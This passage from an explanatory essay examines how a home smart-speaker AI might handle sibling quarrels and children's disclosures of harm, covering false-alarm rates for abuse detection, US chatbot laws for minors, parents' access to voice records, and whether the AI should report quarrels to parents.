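Not alerting a parent achieves little if the parent can open an app and read the conversation. A company could keep these conversations out of the activity feed parents normally see, but parents may have a legal right to the records, so the AI can't promise secrecy. It should tell the child, "Someone who can see this speaker's history might read this. It's safer to tell a grown-up you trust in person."

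*Our business, not the robot's* (Levinson, McKinney and colleagues, 2024) cites ethical concerns that robots in caregiver roles could harm children's psychological and emotional wellbeing. One risk is that an abused child who confides in a smart speaker will feel they have now told someone. If the child talks to the speaker every night and no adult finds out, the child may be worse off than with a speaker that can't hold a conversation.

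### Why most alerts would be mistaken

Some parents might want the AI to watch for serious harm without waiting for a child to report it. This is difficult because quarrels are common and serious harm is rare. The following figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose an assistant hears 100,000 quarrels, and 100 of them involve serious harm. Its detector correctly flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900, or 1,998 quarrels. The company therefore sends parents 2,088 alerts, of which only 90, or about 4%, involve serious harm.

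The real proportion of harmful quarrels could be lower. If 100 children each have one quarrel a day with a sibling, they have 36,500 quarrels a year. If four of those children suffer a severe attack, in line with the US figure, and each suffers it once, about one quarrel in 9,000 involves a severe attack. At that rate, only about one alert in 200 from the same detector would be correct.

A better detector helps a lot, but not enough to make an alert reliable. If the company cut the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% and still caught 90 of the original 100 cases, it would send about 190 alerts, and slightly more than half would be mistaken. In practice, it would probably catch fewer real cases, because stricter detectors usually miss more of them.

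The AI could instead respond to a flag by asking the child, "Are you hurt or scared?" Suppose 80% of children say yes in the 90 detected cases and 5% say yes in the 1,998 false alarms. The company would then alert a parent 172 times instead of 2,088, and 72 of those alerts, or 42%, would be correct. But it would miss 28 of the 100 harmful quarrels instead of 10, and the children it missed might include those most afraid to answer in front of a sibling.

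The harm from a mistake depends on what the AI does next. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds, but an unnecessary message may lead a tired father to punish Ana for something she didn't do. Calling the police because the AI mistook a pillow fight for violence would be worse still. The AI should ask a question on fairly slight evidence and alert a parent on stronger evidence, but it should not call the authorities automatically if it works mainly from sound. An alert such as "Ben said he was scared. Please check on both children" is better than "Abuse detected" because it gives a parent a reason to go and look without stating a conclusion that the AI can't support.

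### What the law requires

US state legislators have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills this year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The best-known new laws mostly concern harm that a chatbot does to a child, such as encouraging self-harm, so they are poorly suited to violence between siblings.

California's Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with most of the new duties starting on July 1, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026). The law builds on one in force since January 2026 that requires protocols for suicide and self-harm. The new law covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong expect that to include some general-purpose chatbots.

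*SB 867* (GovBuddy, 2026), the law that pauses sales of AI toys, exempts a stand-alone voice assistant only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A smart speaker that sets timers probably qualifies, but one that recognizes Ben's voice, remembers his fish and asks how he feels may not. A company that adds mediation to its speaker could therefore bring the product under the law.

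Adam's Law requires chatbot operators that allow child users to have a crisis protocol for suicide and self-harm (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If operators find a credible and imminent threat, they must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. They may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and they must tell the child about it. The protocol is a sensible model for other dangers, but it doesn't cover a child whose brother is beating him. Operators must also carry out risk assessments, but these cover only harm caused by the child's use of the chatbot.

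Other provisions are more useful here. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt others or discouraging a child from raising safety concerns with an appropriate adult. They may give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The law also leaves the chatbot's memory of past conversations off unless a parent turns it on, which protects privacy but makes it harder to notice that Ben has sounded frightened four times this month. The law makes an exception for information necessary to ensure the child's safety, but it is unclear whether a record of old quarrels qualifies.

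New York's law has a broader definition, covering AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses through "writing or sound", according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). It exempts only customer service, technical assistance and similar uses, so an assistant that chats with children about anything seems likely to be covered. The law bars companies from offering 12 categories of unsafe features to minors or to users whose age they haven't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

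Even if a company alerted the authorities about a violent sibling, the authorities' response might depend on where the family lives. The University of New Hampshire notes that US states have no consistent laws on responding to sibling abuse.

### Telling on a sister

Most quarrels don't involve danger, but parents may still want to know about them. A mother who comes home to two sulking children could ask the speaker what happened, or set it to send her a report of every fight.

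Children already report each other's misdeeds. *I'm Telling!* (Den Bak and Ross, 1996), a study of young siblings at home, found that parents more often dealt with the misdeed than scolded the child for telling. When Ben tells on Ana, she can answer him, and their mother knows that he has a stake in the quarrel. But a report from a smart speaker sounds neutral even if it contains only what Ben told it.

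Levinson and colleagues explored a related question at a museum workshop, where parents and children considered what Haru, the companion robot, should be allowed to do at home. In one scenario, a girl eats an extra cookie, and families considered whether Haru could tell her parents if they asked. The researchers analyzed answers from six families with children aged 7 to 11. Across all the scenarios, which also covered homework and a messy bedroom, the children said yes significantly more often than their parents. Before discussing the questions, children and parents agreed on only about half of them.

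A 7-year-old girl thought the robot, Haru, should tell the parents about the cookie. Her mother disagreed: "A robot doesn't need to tattle on you." She wanted to hear the truth from her daughter, and she worried that the robot's version might differ from the girl's. Another mother objected to a tattling robot and considered the cookie the child's business. The sample is tiny, and families who attend a robot workshop may not be typical. Still, both mothers objected even though the parents in the scenario had asked, so they would presumably object more to a robot that volunteered the information. The children may have been more willing to let the robot tell because they hadn't yet thought about being caught themselves.

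### Recordings as evidence

A parent may not need the AI to tell on anyone, because the smart speaker's history may contain what the children said to it. This history is no better evidence of who started a fight than what the AI heard at the time. If the log contains "Ana hit me", either someone said it or the speaker misheard, and neither proves that Ana hit anyone. A child who learns that a parent reads the log can also put an accusation in it on purpose.

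US privacy law gives parents considerable control over these records. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from a child under 13, including recordings of the child's voice. Parents can review the information and ask the company to delete it. Since April 2026, companies have also had to follow amended rules that forbid keeping it indefinitely. Adam's Law does not stop parents from requesting a child's data under California's privacy act.

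Companies haven't always deleted what parents asked them to. Fairplay says that in 2019 it and another group complained to federal regulators, alleging that Amazon kept children's data even after families had deleted the recordings. Fairplay credits the complaint with changing Amazon's practices. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle government claims that it had kept children's voice recordings too long and failed to honor parents' deletion requests.

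These rules rely on parents to protect a child's privacy, which works when the threat is a company. They do little for a child who wants privacy from a parent, and a parent who is hurting a child could have the evidence deleted. Adam's Law requires operators to keep certain records for at least three years, but only those that concern serious self-harm.

### Openness and a child's confidence

The best reason to tell parents about quarrels is that they can act on a pattern. One shove may mean nothing, but a mother who learns that Ben has complained of shoves on nine evenings can watch more closely. According to the University of New Hampshire bulletin, parents are sometimes unaware of aggression between their children. On average, though, parents may not underestimate it. In *Does Bullying Occur behind Closed Doors?*, researchers asked parents and children how often a sibling had bullied the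 child in the past six months, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (at least weekly). Parents' answers averaged 1.93 and children's 1.60. Even with these averages, parents in some families could have missed the bullying entirely.

The AI should never encourage a child to keep secrets with it, and a parent could fairly say that an 8-year-old has no right to keep secrets with a company's product. But the AI can choose not to volunteer a report without concealing anything, much as a babysitter doesn't list every squabble when the parents come home.

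The argument for keeping what children say confidential is that they may stop asking the AI for help if they expect it to report them. Ana might admit that she grabbed the tablet to settle things with Ben, but not if her mother will hear about it. Fairplay, which campaigns against these devices, also argues that children play differently when they know they are being watched. It has reason to stress the drawbacks, but the effect is plausible. A child who is being harmed might stay silent for the same reason, and that silence would do far more harm.

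But complete confidentiality isn't possible. As Fairplay puts it, "devices don't keep secrets". If the AI lets Ben believe their conversation is private and his mother then reads the log, he may not trust either of them with his next problem.

Families will also want different things. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, raises that objection to a federal chatbot bill, and it applies equally to a company that imposes one reporting rule on every family. Parents could reasonably choose more reporting for a 5-year-old than for a 14-year-old, or more after a child has been hurt. Whatever they choose, the AI should explain the rule to the children in words they understand: "I don't report arguments to your mom. If I think someone is in danger, I'll try to get a safe grown-up. Your mom might be able to see what you say to me."

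By default, the AI should not report ordinary quarrels to parents. If Ben says, "Tell Mom that Ana pushed me," it can pass that on as a message from him, without presenting it as fact. If his mother asks who started the fight over the tablet, it can say, "I didn't see it, but Ana and Ben can tell you what happened. They agreed that Ben has the tablet until dinner." She needs to know about the agreement to enforce it.
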